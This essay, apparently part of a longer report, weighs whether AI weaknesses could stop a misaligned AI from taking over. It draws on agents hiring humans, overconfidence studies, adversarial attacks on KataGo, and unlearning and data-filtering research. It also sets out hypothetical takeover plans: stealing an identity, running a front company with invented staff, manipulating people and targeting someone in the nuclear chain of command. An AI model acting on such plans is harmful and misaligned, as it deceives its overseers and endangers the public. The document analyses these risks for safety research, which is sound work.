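An AI might use an online marketplace to hire people for tasks it can't do itself. RentAHuman, a website that lets AI agents do this, launched in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed there on one day that month. At least 99 were posted through channels designed for software, though people may have been responsible for some of those. The median price was $25 per worker. Some of the jobs involved fraudulent accounts, impersonation or getting past login checks. Workers could not reliably tell who was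 hiring them, because the site labelled almost every poster "human", including all those using the software channels. They also saw only their own task, not its purpose.

The marketplace attracted applicants much more successfully than it got work done. Only 37 jobs were marked "completed", and the site showed no places filled for 35 of them. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 jobs with one false alarm, so a site could make the worst uses considerably harder by screening jobs. Even without screening, any worker might become suspicious and refuse.

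### Another AI

An AI can get help from another AI that is good at different things. AI Digest reports that in the AI Village, Grok 4 was stuck for days trying to make a personal website until Claude 3.7 built and published it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly wrote several novels and a collection of four thousand poems, but it relied on Claude for titles and continuity checks, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

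A copy of the same AI will usually have the same gap, and models from rival companies may share it too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forecast whether they would solve each of 100 difficult programming tasks. All three made the same forecast for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared forecasts were right. In most cases, a model that asked the other two for a second opinion would have received the same wrong forecast. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs in finished work, all three agreed on 44 percent of the tasks, and 38 percent of the shared forecasts were right.

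### A plan that never needs the skill

An AI may not need a substitute for a skill it lacks. If it can't do a backflip, for example, it can choose a plan that doesn't require one.

The argument for expecting an AI to work around a missing skill is that training on many kinds of task rewards an accurate picture of the world, including the AI's own shortcomings. A capable AI would then know what it was bad at and plan accordingly. If it needed to do a backflip but couldn't, it could look for a way to learn without arousing suspicion, perhaps by manipulating someone into training it.

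One counterargument is that a takeover would require a long, secret plan involving many unpredictable people, and the AI could never perfect every step in advance. It would have no training data on running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so it would sometimes have to guess, and it would lose if people discovered the plan before it was ready. Driverless cars took much longer to develop than people expected, partly because of rare events outside their training data. Failed attempts by earlier AIs might also have put people on guard.

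An AI can avoid plans that require a skill such as doing backflips, but every long plan involves unfamiliar situations. This is a good reason to doubt that an early AGI could carry out a flawless conspiracy, although people have organised successful coups without first practising on many examples. Some catastrophes, such as a biological attack, may also involve fewer unfamiliar steps than a conspiracy that lasts for years. A patient AI could also put off the riskiest steps until it had improved, unless it expected a rival AI to overtake it first.

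### A good engineer and a bad strategist

Strategy is harder to replace than most skills. Still, *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Knight Lee, 2024) argues that an early AGI might be bad at strategy and yet be dangerous.

Training gets good results where developers can evaluate what an AI does, and engineering is much easier to evaluate than strategy. To test long-term strategy properly, developers would have to let the AI make a decision, wait years, and see whether the decision had advanced the AI's goals. Toner makes a similar point about business strategy in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*.

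Evolution improved human judgement over hundreds of thousands of years, but it favoured engineering skill much less, because once one person had invented the spear, everyone else could copy it. Knight Lee compares engineering to mental arithmetic. By some estimates, the brain has more computing power than a machine that does a quadrillion calculations a second, yet people struggle to add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in their heads. Humans may be nearly as inefficient at engineering without realising it, because every other animal is even worse.

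In December 2024, Knight Lee thought the best AIs were about equally poor at engineering and wisdom. They have since become much better at engineering, at least in software, as the UK institute's hacking tests show. It is less clear how much their strategy has improved, partly because strategy is hard to evaluate.

An AI that is bad at strategy might still take over if its engineering were good enough. Knight Lee writes that if it could build machines that copy themselves, "even a chatbot-like level of strategizing might be enough." The AI might also build another AI that is better at strategy. But people's methods of controlling AI would be more likely to work against it than against an AI that was good at everything.

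Knight Lee adds that the AI might make up for poor intuition by thinking much longer about each decision. Seth Herd, in a comment on the post, agrees that careful thought can often replace talent. Herd accepts that people have an evolved sense of danger that an AGI would lack. But Herd argues that people learn wisdom mostly from stories of others' successes and failures, which an AI can study too, rather than by making decisions and waiting years for the results. Herd also doubts that an early AGI would be much better than people at engineering, which takes creativity and knowledge of materials as well as mathematics.

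Knight Lee replies that stories are a biased sample, because people pass on surprising ones and those that fit their beliefs, and leave out important details. An unwise person might study stories for decades and become only about one standard deviation wiser. This reply also weakens the suggestion that an AI could compensate by thinking for longer, and Lee then says that longer thinking might not help very much. This leaves the more modest claim that an AI is unlikely to overtake people at engineering and strategy at exactly the same time. Herd's best answer is that the gap may not last, because an AGI would probably outpace people in every field fairly quickly.

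Nintil considers an AI that is very fast, remembers everything and plans better than any human, but has no advanced nanotechnology, cannot improve itself much, and manipulates people no better than the best human con artist. It may also be unable to write poetry or fold clothes. The essay assumes that this AI wants to make the Earth uninhabitable and that all safeguards have failed, to focus on whether the AI would succeed.

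In one scenario, the AI steals an identity, registers a company online and hires a chief of staff to represent it in person. It poses as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance, and invents colleagues on the company's chat system so the real employees won't wonder how so few people get so much done. The company builds robots until the factory can run itself. Alternatively, the AI might pay strangers to do small tasks that add up to its plan. It might also search a department store's records for someone in the American nuclear chain of command, find out when they shop there, and have their phone stolen.

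Andon Market and RentAHuman have since made the hiring in these scenarios look fairly ordinary, but the robots are still hard to build. Nintil doubts that anyone could engineer great ones without trial and error and experts on site, and expects that someone would eventually notice a fully automated factory. This difficulty also affects an AI that is a good engineer but a bad strategist. Superb engineering can replace strategy only if the engineering needs few people. If the AI's machines need years of testing by human staff, it must hide its aims from them for years, which takes the strategic skill it lacks.

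### Whether an AI knows what it is bad at

Substitution works only if the AI notices its weakness, as Luna did, and understands it correctly.

In 2025 the AI Village held a contest to see which agent could make the most profit from an online merchandise shop. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent much of it struggling with what it thought was broken software. In AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini describes an unresponsive "Publish" button, files it could not reach and a browser that stopped working. The human editor adds that one fault, in the terminal, was real, but that most of the "bugs" were Gemini's own misplaced clicks and wrongly filled fields. Toner explains that Gemini couldn't click properly or work out that this was the problem.

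Gemini asked the organisers for help by email but ignored their reply, then published an appeal titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". One of the organisers eventually found that it was misusing a tool for locating things on the screen. Gemini finished last, with a profit of $22 compared with the winner's $126, and suggested giving the money to a project for making browsers more stable. It had a tool, human helpers and other AIs available, but it was trying to solve a different problem from the one the organiser found.

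Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, but researchers have found overconfidence in many others. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts to write short programs. A model gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and it could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Every model overestimated how likely it was to succeed, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would manage. Several Claude Sonnet models learned from their failures to accept fewer contracts and earned much more, while some other models barely changed. The models' choices were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. The researchers conclude that this overconfidence limits the current risk from some kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as acquiring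 resources where failure has serious consequences, but they warn that models' self-knowledge could improve rapidly.

After each attempt at a programming task, Kaddour and colleagues had another agent built on the same model review the work and estimate the chance that it was correct. The estimates had larger errors on the harder tasks.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
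| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Estimates made during a task usually fell as the work went on, but they fell about as much when the agent eventually succeeded as when it failed.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on household tasks in simulated rooms. The models generally expected near-complete success beforehand, and late in the tasks they overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one test, the simulation made a model drop bread that it had to eat. The model saw its empty hand and reported progress, though the bread lay in plain view on the floor. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may judge their own abilities and progress more accurately.

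Recognising a problem is also not enough if the AI carries on regardless. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 64 impossible tasks to GPT-5.5, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 84 percent of the tasks, but it also stopped and gave the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 41 percent. This shows that an AI can notice an obstacle and still fail to change its plan. It doesn't directly test whether an AI knows its own weaknesses, because nobody could have completed the tasks.

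Developers can partly correct these faults. Chen and colleagues raised the share of proper responses from 45 to 94 percent by changing the software around the model, though only on the tasks they had used to choose the changes. When they did the same for customer-service tasks, the score on new impossible tasks did not improve, and success on new possible ones fell from 59 to 28 percent. Training the model itself may work better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small agents for accurate forecasts, and one learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at the tasks.

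An AI's confidence is informative even without retraining. The models in the household tests were generally more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and Yang and colleagues made the confidence scores more accurate by rescaling them against each model's past results. A misaligned AI could make a similar correction if it kept a record of its own failures. This would be easy for programming but nearly impossible for a takeover, because the AI would have few chances to practise.

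## How quickly developers remove weaknesses

Even if an AI can't work around a weakness, its developers may fix the problem. Companies compete to sell the most useful models, and embarrassing failures are obvious things to fix. If developers removed every serious weakness before an AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, weaknesses would give people no protection.

### The argument that weaknesses won't last

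Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, gave a general reason to expect this in Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*. He thinks any AI with enough cognitive power to affect whether humanity survives will probably have gone through "strong, general optimization pressures". Optimization pressure is anything that keeps favouring the versions of a system that perform better, as training and testing do. It is general if it acts on many skills. An AI that had gone through enough of it should have few serious gaps in its abilities.

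The pressure to remove weaknesses could come from the developers or from the AI itself. The practical ways to build a very capable AI all seem to involve a lot of optimization, so its developers will probably have removed its weaknesses already. If they haven't, an AI above a certain level of ability would have reason to improve itself, assuming it could. The thesis therefore fails only if neither the developers nor the AI removes the weaknesses.

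Yudkowsky put its probability at 75 percent. The exception he describes is an AI that people make by using huge amounts of computing power on known algorithms, and then somehow prevent from changing itself or building other agents. Arbital treats this prevention as the harder part, because people would have to keep control over what a very capable system does to itself.

The 75 percent is hard to interpret because "optimized" is vague. The word might mean only that nobody creates a powerful AI by accident. In that case the thesis is nearly certain, and even Yudkowsky's exception arguably satisfies it, since well-known algorithms were themselves carefully designed. Or it might mean that some process has improved every important skill so much that no large gaps remain. That is much less certain, and only in this sense does the thesis imply that weaknesses will disappear.

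The opposing argument is that AI developers, like other software developers, fix the faults that affect their product. A company that builds an AI to make paperclips will correct its mistakes about wire and machinery, but not about geopolitics. The AI could therefore be excellent at its job and still be very bad at taking over a country.

Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best in a matter of months, but they could practice by playing against themselves as fast as their computers allowed. An AI can't practice staging a coup that way, so developers might take longer to remove a weakness at that task.

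The software argument works well for an AI with a single narrow purpose, but less well for the leading companies, which each sell one model to programmers, lawyers, scientists and salespeople. Their customers want planning and persuasion, and a developer who improves those skills for business may improve them for politics too. Armies and foreign ministries might also pay for geopolitical skill directly. Whether developers could fix a dangerous weakness is therefore more uncertain than whether they would want to.

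### Four causes of uneven ability

In an October 2025 talk, Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave four reasons why AI may stay uneven even as it improves. She did not give timings, but each reason suggests how quickly a weakness should disappear.

The first is that some tasks are much easier to check than others, which Knight Lee's argument about strategy also relied on. When a computer can check the answer, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works very well for mathematics and programming. A weakness in such a task should disappear within months once a developer makes a serious effort to remove it.

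Toner contrasts this with planning a child's summer, which means comparing camps by length, reviews, accreditation and which friends are going. This takes little intelligence, but the result is quite hard to score automatically. Weaknesses at such tasks should disappear more slowly, either through general progress or because someone finds a usable way to score them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, expected the same pattern from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it came out in September 2026. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but suspected that it would do best where answers are verifiable and have many problems with open-ended tasks. This was a prediction, as he had not had early access to the model.

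The second cause is whether anyone can give the model the information it needs. A program's code is text, so a user can paste it in. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages her research centre's finances. The colleague has to use several awkward websites, know which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. An organisation could write all this down and connect an AI to its systems, perhaps within months, but the next organisation would have to repeat most of the work, so developers can't remove this weakness for everyone at once. An AI trying to take over a particular institution would need the same kind of local knowledge.

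The third cause is opponents. Unlike a scientist who uses an AI, hackers, dishonest customers and enemy armies want it to fail, and they can look for a new trick after developers fix the last one. Toner says that models have become harder to fool, but that people who put in the time and effort can still fool them. Developers may never completely remove this kind of weakness, because the task changes whenever the AI improves.

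The last cause is physical work. Weaknesses in it should take years to fix because physical experiments take time. Automated laboratories can already mix powders or liquids and measure the results, but Toner's husband, a chemist, spends much of his time building parts, finding out why they don't quite work and building different ones. Toner doubts that an AI without decades of such experience could replace a senior scientist, even as an adviser on a video call.

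Robots may be an exception. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives scores from an early version of a test of how well language models can understand, plan and act in the real world. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79 and 78, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. Artificial Analysis was already adding harder tasks. Fixing a broken instrument with a food container is much harder than scoring well on one new test, but language models seem to be learning to control bodies faster than Toner's account suggests.

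### Weaknesses that developers removed quickly

Brown and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that OpenAI's GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about 9 percent of five-digit sums right. OpenAI took about three years to fix this weakness, partly by adding a tool to ChatGPT for paying users in July 2023 that let the model write and run programs, so it no longer had to do such sums unaided.

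Vision is a later example. Toner describes models from late 2024 that correctly answered about half the questions on a test of PhD-level science but struggled to determine whether two lines crossed once or twice. The best models have since become far better at simple visual questions, but in late 2026 they still got some wrong.

AI models have also steadily improved at using a computer, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at in the AI Village. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and took roughly 75 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

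The ARC-AGI tests give the best-dated record of how quickly developers remove weaknesses. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the visual puzzles that Morris and colleagues used in their jaggedness index. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts an AI into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. The AI has to explore, work out both, and plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all of the games.

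Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on the puzzles. When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out, the best models scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores, and Mowshowitz reported the November scores.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
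| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | best available | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

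Developers almost eliminated one nearly total weakness in eighteen months and removed most of another in six. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize found that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that the near-perfect score belonged to the surrounding software, or "harness". That is a fair point about what the model can do by itself, but anyone who uses an AI, or is harmed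 by one, has to deal with the whole system. The difference also shows how easy a repair can be, since the score rose by more than 35 points without retraining the model, and the adapted runs cost less.

Smaller teams did something similar with much weaker equipment. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used an openly available model and no internet access. It scored 87.22 on the puzzles with four modest graphics processors and 75.56 on the games with one larger one. In the games, the agents tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves, then kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. As the title implies, no single technique accounted for the result. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in that year's competition was 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent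 a year earlier.

These repairs are impressive, but the weaknesses were unusually easy to fix. The puzzles and games are small, a computer can score them instantly, and whoever does best gets prize money and a good deal of publicity. A skill that nobody measures gets none of this attention. The ARC record is good evidence that developers can remove a weakness in months when they know about it, want to fix it and can score the result, but it provides very little evidence about how quickly they could remove a weakness in geopolitics.

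### A simple trick that still beats Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a simple weakness that its developers have been trying to fix since 2022. By the reasoning above, Go programs should have no such weaknesses left, because computers have been better than people at Go for about a decade and can score a game instantly.

In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then to surround and capture the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger, and the attacker won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It could still win when KataGo examined up to ten million positions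 per move, yet human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick and used it to beat several leading programs without a computer's help.

The researchers had also found a cruder trick, which got KataGo to end the game too early by passing. That was easy to fix with a hand-written rule, described on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, that forbids KataGo to pass until it has no legal moves left outside its own territory. Nobody found an equally simple rule for the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more ambitious defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

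KataGo's developer had already begun the first of these. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games against itself started from positions based on the attack. The resulting versions never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained the attacker further, it learned a slight variation that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version, with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. The developer added the new positions to KataGo's training, and another variation then won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also found an unrelated attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91 percent of games when KataGo examined fewer positions per move, and training the attacker took only 6 percent as much computing as training KataGo had.

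In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of games at the highest setting. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender, won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. The defence helped, especially when KataGo examined more positions per move.

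The third defence replaced the type of neural network inside the program, in case the old design caused the weakness. The new program reached the level of top professionals but lost 78 percent of its games against a version of the ring attack.

This weakness is hard to fix because rings are rare when a program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them, and because they come in a huge number of variations. People who understand one variation understand them all, but KataGo seems to learn them more or less one at a time. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any particular attack took little computing, but that in the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

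The newest version they attacked is from May 2024, so newer ones may do better. But according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specialised versions of the program, training to fix blind spots was still continuing in 2025, and Go programs in general were still weak with very large groups and races to capture.

KataGo went through enormous optimization pressure and still failed at something amateurs find easy, which is a problem for the stronger reading of Yudkowsky's thesis. But that pressure was narrow, because it came almost entirely from opponents that played like KataGo. A language model trains on far more varied material, but it too may have blind spots in situations that are rare in its training.

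It is less clear that such a blind spot would protect anyone. KataGo still easily beats every ordinary opponent. To find the trick, the researchers had to train a program against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. They could also check how KataGo would respond in any position. People fighting an escaped AI would have to find such a weakness in advance, perhaps by testing another copy, and hope that the AI didn't learn from its first defeat.

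### Easy questions that AI still gets wrong

Most weaknesses don't have an opponent searching for them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary problem: a model may sometimes fail at an easy task it is able to do. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

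The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They scored 100 percent when they needed only one success in four, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4 percent. Some smaller, faster models did far worse, and the worst one the researchers chart scored 18.6 percent.

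Much of the drop is what one would expect from occasional slips. If a model has a 0.97 chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four answers right in a row is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

A job with a hundred such steps would go perfectly only about 5 percent of the time. The best models can answer these questions, but they would need a way to catch their own mistakes before anyone could trust them with a long series of easy steps.

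In May and June 2026, the researchers tried out candidate questions on five models and kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This makes the exam harder than a random set of easy questions, so the scores exaggerate how often a model fails at everyday tasks. The best models of November could answer nearly all of the questions, about six months after at least one model had got each of them wrong. This may overstate how quickly developers removed weaknesses, because one of the five models was small and cheap, and the strongest may never have found some of these questions hard.

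Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, presumably because more reasoning can't recover a detail that the model misperceived. Unclear questions may have caused some of these errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of simple visual perception, found that they caused many apparent failures in its pilot. They probably explain little of the result for the strongest models in Google's exam, because a model that gets the expected answer on some attempts must be able to understand the question.

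*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company launched the exam with a three-week contest, which offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still fail. Developers can use the winning entries as a list of weaknesses to fix, which may help make the exam obsolete.

### Which weaknesses are likely to last

A weakness tends to disappear within months if developers know about it, care about it and can score attempts automatically. This has happened with weaknesses in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar computer games. Mistakes on easy questions fall quickly at first, but the last few percent of mistakes are hard to remove. Weaknesses last longest where success is hard to judge, where the necessary knowledge is local or unwritten, or where an opponent keeps trying new ways to win.

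An AI's weakness at hacking is one of the least likely to last. Breaking into a computer network happens entirely on computers, and the AI can tell at once whether it has worked. Developers also have commercial reasons to improve the underlying skills, since the same programming ability helps to defend networks. Avoiding alert human defenders may take longer to master, though. Running a secret campaign for political power is much harder to train, because nobody can score it for years, much of what the AI would need to know is in people's heads, and its opponents would adapt. So the weaknesses that protect people from a long, patient takeover will probably outlast the ones that protect them from misuse.

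That pattern could change if developers found a good way to score strategy, for example with realistic simulations, or if practice at easily checked tasks improved judgement more generally. Both seem plausible. A developer could also choose not to fix a weakness because fixing it would make the model more dangerous, but this would only work if competitors did the same, and a model without the weakness would usually be easier to sell.

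## Experiments that take a skill away and try to restore it

A developer could also create a weakness on purpose. One proposal is to build an AI that lacks knowledge of the few subjects it would most need to take over the world, such as biochemistry, but is good at everything else. Perhaps few customers would miss this knowledge, just as people don't mind that an image generator can't do quantum mechanics. Such an AI might do useful safety research without having the knowledge to take over. The main objection is again that competitors would build an AI without the gap.

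In small-scale experiments, researchers have taken some knowledge or a skill away from a model and then measured how much training brings it back. These experiments are the nearest thing to a controlled test of whether weaknesses are easy to remove, because researchers can compare models that differ in little except the missing knowledge. When a natural weakness disappears between one commercial model and the next, the developers have usually changed many things at once.

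The two main methods are unlearning and filtering. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose something it has learned. Filtering removes the relevant text from the training data, so the model never learns it.

### Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used three unlearning methods to make language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, forget several sets of facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events. In their main results, accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5 percent.

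They then retrained the model on 628 of the forgotten facts and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that don't reveal each other. The World Health Organization began in 1948, for example, but knowing that doesn't help anyone date a different event. If retraining on some facts brought back the others, the model must have had them all along. The measure was:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

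Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent for facts the model had learned in its original training. For example, if the original model got 60 percent of the questions right, the unlearned one might get 53 percent. The measure somewhat exaggerates how much knowledge survived, because a model that knew nothing would still get 25 percent by guessing among four options, which in this example is a recovery rate of 42 percent. Even so, most of the knowledge was still there.

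The retraining need not involve the forgotten subject at all. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, a 2024 paper on two unlearning methods, reports that training on ordinary web text restored unlearned biology knowledge, usually within 100 steps. (A step is one small adjustment of the model after it processes a batch of text.)

Some later methods remove skills more durably. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) suggests that Deeb and Roger got poor results because they allowed too much damage to other skills. In its experiments, unlearning survived retraining when it did no such damage, but as little as 0.1 percent damage could make it reversible. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model forget five topics and retrained it on two of them. Its accuracy on the other three was 5 percent after 200 steps and only 15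 percent after 1,000.

These encouraging results show that unlearning can work on small collections of facts. But *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes unlearned models as recovering surprisingly quickly, for reasons researchers don't understand well.

### Filtering lasts longer

Filtering training data is more expensive to test because it requires training a model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. They wanted to keep the models from learning certain biology related to biological weapons, though the facts they tested were fairly harmless in themselves. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents.

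The researchers measured the loss of skill with multiple-choice questions. A model could get 46 percent on the standard test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated tests of general knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model.

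The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best methods applied to finished models could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing power. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 creating the relatively harmless data and tests used in this field.

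They also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would protect them better than leaving them ignorant. The false material added no clear benefit to filtering, and further training on it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect it made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Two follow-ups in 2026 used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested removing whole documents, and also removing individual medical words and phrases, because a model can learn from fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for instance, had learned some French from English web pages that quoted it.

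The largest models scored around chance on two medical exams, but were only slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". When the researchers removed medical words and phrases from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the result matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict medical text took 13 times as many tokens after the best filtering as after unlearning.

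In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for their largest models, which had about a billion parameters.

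| Method | Medical text needed to recover | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5× |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 20× |

Suppression had little effect on general text. It made the model worse at biology questions, but much less so than at medical ones. Its advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, with restoring the skill taking 3 times as much text in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest. It is unknown whether this trend continues in the best commercial models, which are far larger than any of these.

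Every method in the table failed after a tiny amount of retraining. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010 percent of the model's original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering withstood 300 million tokens, or about 0.05 percent of the original training. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the gap. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, well before it learns many facts, but it needs the facts to answer difficult questions. The unfiltered models in the later study were also small and briefly trained, so their performance was fairly easy to match.

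### Missing facts and missing skills

An AI can use a fact it never learned if it finds it in a document. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions along with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. Filtering may therefore achieve little if the AI can find the facts on the web. The researchers point out that a person could do the same search, so the AI would add less to the risk of misuse. This is less reassuring about takeover, because a misaligned AI only needs to read the page itself.

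A model may also be able to infer a fact it has been made to forget. If it knows that Ben's mother is Ann and that Ann's mother is Clara, it can work out that Clara is Ben's grandmother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this problem with family relationships and found that fully removing one fact could require removing more than ten others. None of the four unlearning methods, tried on four models, could remove at least 80 percent of what it needed to while preserving at least 80 percent of the other facts. A better reasoner could presumably recover more from the facts that remained, so keeping a model ignorant of something may become harder as AI improves.

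An AI that is bad at planning can't fix that just by finding a page about planning, so a missing general skill should give more lasting protection than missing facts. But a general skill is also much harder to keep out of an AI by filtering its training data. Novels, recipes, business reports and computer programs all contain examples of planning, and a developer who removed them all would have little left to train on. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language. Planning is probably more like a general tendency. Filtering therefore works best on the kind of knowledge that an AI can most easily look up.

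Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove narrower skills in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. But when they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with models that could add and subtract but had supposedly lost the ability to multiply and divide.

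A new network trained to copy the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The researchers used this to improve ordinary unlearning. They made a model unlearn a skill, then trained a new network to copy it, and the new network relearned the skill much more slowly than the model it copied. A version of the method that used less computing could match the durability of perfect filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the computing needed to retrain from scratch.

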